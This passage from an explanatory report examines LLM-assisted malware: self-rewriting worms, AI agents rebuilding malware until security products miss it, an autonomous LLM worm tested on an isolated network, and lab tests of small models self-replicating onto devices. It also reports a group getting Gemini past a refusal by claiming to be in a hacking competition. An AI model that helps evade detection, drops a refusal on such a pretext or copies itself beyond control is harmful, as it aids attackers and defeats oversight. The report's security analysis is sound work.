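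The process was also only semi-automated. When a variant failed to compile (turn into a program that can run), a researcher with expertise in malware repaired it by hand before the next function went in, so errors could not pile up. Even with this help, the researchers could say only that at least 66% of the variants that evaded detection, across four of the programs, still did what the original did. They point out that an attacker with ordinary programming knowledge could make the same repairs, but a worm on a victim's computer has no one to make them.

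These figures don't quite measure uplift either, because they compare each variant with the unmodified malware. An attacker without an LLM could have used a rule-based engine, so the uplift is only what the LLM achieves beyond that. The 618 variants also overlap heavily. Each one in a series keeps the functions already rewritten and rewrites one more, so they amount to far fewer than 618 independent trials.

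Meanwhile, someone was trying to build the rewriting into the malware itself, as Zimmerman and Zollikofer had done. In early June 2025, Google found PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code. One version was meant to do this every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) rates it as experimental because its author had switched off the function for updating its code and the program showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets linked to it.

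By 2026, at least one group was using AI to rewrite malware for real attacks, though separate AI agents (LLMs that carry out long tasks with software tools) did the rewriting, whereas Synthetic Cancer rewrites itself. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose activity matches public reporting on the group called Midnight Blizzard. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, and only then prepared it for use against victims.

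An unreliable rewriter is much less of a problem for an attacker who can test each rewrite before using it. If half of all rewrites fail, the attacker needs two attempts on average to get a working copy and loses only a little time. A worm that sends out its rewrites untested would lose half of its new copies in every generation at the same failure rate. An LLM that rewrites malware is therefore probably more useful to an attacker who is still developing the malware than it is inside a worm.

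Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage for defenders, who could once slow a group of attackers by publishing a new signature, which forced its members to rebuild their tools. It adds that attackers can now outpace detection "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how long rebuilding took with and without AI. It seems very likely that AI made the attackers faster here, but by an unknown amount. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of what a typical attacker does.

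### Emails, clicks and attachments

Attackers have adopted AI for deceptive emails. Almost every notable AI tool that Google saw on criminal forums in 2025 was advertised as able to help with phishing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI made attackers more productive at social engineering in the last quarter of that year. The Russian group went further, using AI workflows to register web addresses, set up servers, send the phishing emails and watch for victims, while people mostly adjusted the instructions.

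None of this establishes that an LLM writes more persuasive emails than a person does. Testing that would require sending LLM-written messages to some recipients and human-written ones to others, chosen at random, and comparing how many fell for each. The result would depend heavily on which human messages were used. An expert who spends an hour on each recipient is a demanding comparison, but the 2019 study of hijacked accounts suggests that few real attackers work that way. Even an LLM that only equalled the expert would let an attacker send thousands of expert-quality emails instead of a handful.

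The click rate in such an experiment also doesn't measure the chance that a worm like Synthetic Cancer infects the next computer. Clicking a link usually just opens a web page, and the attacker still needs the victim to do something there, such as type a password. An attached program has to get past email filters, warnings and the computer's own settings. As an invented example, suppose 40% of recipients would click a link in a certain email. If the email carried a program instead, half the email systems blocked it, and only a quarter of the people willing to click would also run it, the rate would fall to 5%.

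Skilled attackers can avoid the harder route of getting victims to run a program. The Russian group mainly got in by abusing the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services.

### A worm that needs nobody to open a file

Synthetic Cancer needed a person to open an attachment before it could spread, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 spreads without that step. It looks for weaknesses in the machines it can reach, such as outdated software or poor configuration, and uses an LLM to work out an attack for each. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, with no human guidance.

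| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which it gained elevated access | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |
| Generations reached | 5.1 (at most 7) |

The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That percentage matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. Dividing by the 33 machines gives 70%, which is the better figure for the share of machines compromised.

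The model was open-weight and small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that usually runs AI models. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed such models as too weak for this work because they lose track of passwords they have found, retry attacks that have already failed, and write code with errors. Guan and colleagues compensated with software that stored the model's findings, divided the work into stages, and supplied technical information when needed. With that support, the worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws made public after the model's training had ended.

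The LLM's mistakes also do less lasting damage in this design. In Synthetic Cancer, GPT-4 rewrote the worm itself, so a copy could pass an error on to all its descendants. Guan and colleagues' worm generates new attacks but installs a copy of itself, so a bad idea wastes only one attempt on one machine. The drawback for an attacker is that ordinary signatures can detect files that stay the same from copy to copy, which is the problem Zimmerman and Zollikofer were trying to solve.

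#### How far the result carries over to real networks

The researchers had planted known weaknesses on the machines, which nobody was defending. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the experiment is stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It also says that patching, isolating machines and dividing networks into segments would still block the worm's paths. But patching alone is not enough. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* points out that no software update fixes a weak password, though it also says the prototype does not discover unknown flaws.

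*'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports that not all outside experts saw this as reason to panic. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Horwitz thinks attackers are more likely to use AI soon to improve separate steps, such as phishing or choosing which flaw to exploit, than to release a complete worm. Lahav, quoted in The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), says that odd behaviour can set off security defences, but expects AI to keep improving. These are good reasons to expect a lower infection rate on a defended network, but weaker reasons to expect no infections, since a worm that pays nothing for its computing power can keep trying after many failures.

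*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports laboratory tests at Anthropic of whether small models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. A model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. The research was behind headlines in October 2026 that raised the prospect of worms in household appliances, such as CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026), but it did not observe any such worm in the wild.

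A model that can do most of the steps may still be poor at the whole task, but it could improve quickly. If copying takes ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole sequence works about 35% of the time. At 97% per step, that rises to about 74%. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, with real replicators possible soon afterwards. They also expected such a worm to spread slowly, doubling over days. At one doubling every three days, it would take a month to get from one device to about a thousand. That would give defenders some time, but they would have no central server to shut down.

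### Refusals matter less, but providers still see things

OpenAI had two controls over Synthetic Cancer, refusing requests and closing the account, but neither works against a worm that runs an open-weight model. Attackers have also found ways around the refusals of commercial models. Google describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini for help with a compromised system and was refused. When the group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, Gemini helped. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Russian group used Claude, which has safeguards, for much of its operation before Anthropic stopped it.

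A provider can still monitor how its model is used and cut off access. An Iranian group once pasted a script into Gemini that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. Google would not have seen the script if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computer.

Open weights remove this oversight only if the attacker also runs the model. In June 2025, the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen querying an LLM in a live operation. It queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through the model-hosting company Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could in principle have blocked this access. PROMPTSTEAL used the model to generate commands for finding and copying documents, not to rewrite itself.

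### Attacks in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), attributes these attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks and that security teams originally used to test their own defences (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Compared with people working without them, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little, partly because attackers can use cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

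The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It described the tools as offering no new capability but contributing to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because attackers become more capable when they can try known techniques on many more targets in the same time.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Skilled people have also carried out fast intrusions without AI, so it is unclear from these times alone how much of the speed came from the model.

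The NCSC describes the rise without giving a count, so its size is hard to quantify. The frameworks it describes are "noisy", meaning easy to detect, so defenders may have noticed a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attacks were increasing more slowly than discoveries of flaws.

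AI also helps defenders. Much of that surge came from software companies using AI to find and fix flaws, sometimes hundreds in one update. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November statement, still expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw. This tested what models can do, whereas the November statement described what attackers were doing. Attacks in 2027 may therefore be more original than those of autumn 2026.

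### Did the threat mature in a few months?

Zollikofer's forecast was too early. PROMPTFLUX, the closest known successor in the wild, turned up about 15 months after the forecast and did not yet work. Anthropic's cases of attackers rebuilding malware with AI date from December 2025 at the earliest, 21 months after the forecast. The first worm to run its own LLM on the machines it infected appeared after 27 months, in a laboratory. Attackers may have done some of these things earlier without anyone noticing, but probably not by the summer of 2024, when GPT-4-class models were still making the errors that had stopped the prototype.

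He was right, though, that smaller and better models would increase the danger, and Guan and colleagues' worm depends on such models. None of these reports describes a worm that rewrites itself and emails itself from victim to victim in real attacks. The attackers skilled enough to build one were already getting into organisations with stolen credentials, fake sign-in requests and unpatched software, none of which requires a victim's computer to run an unsigned program.
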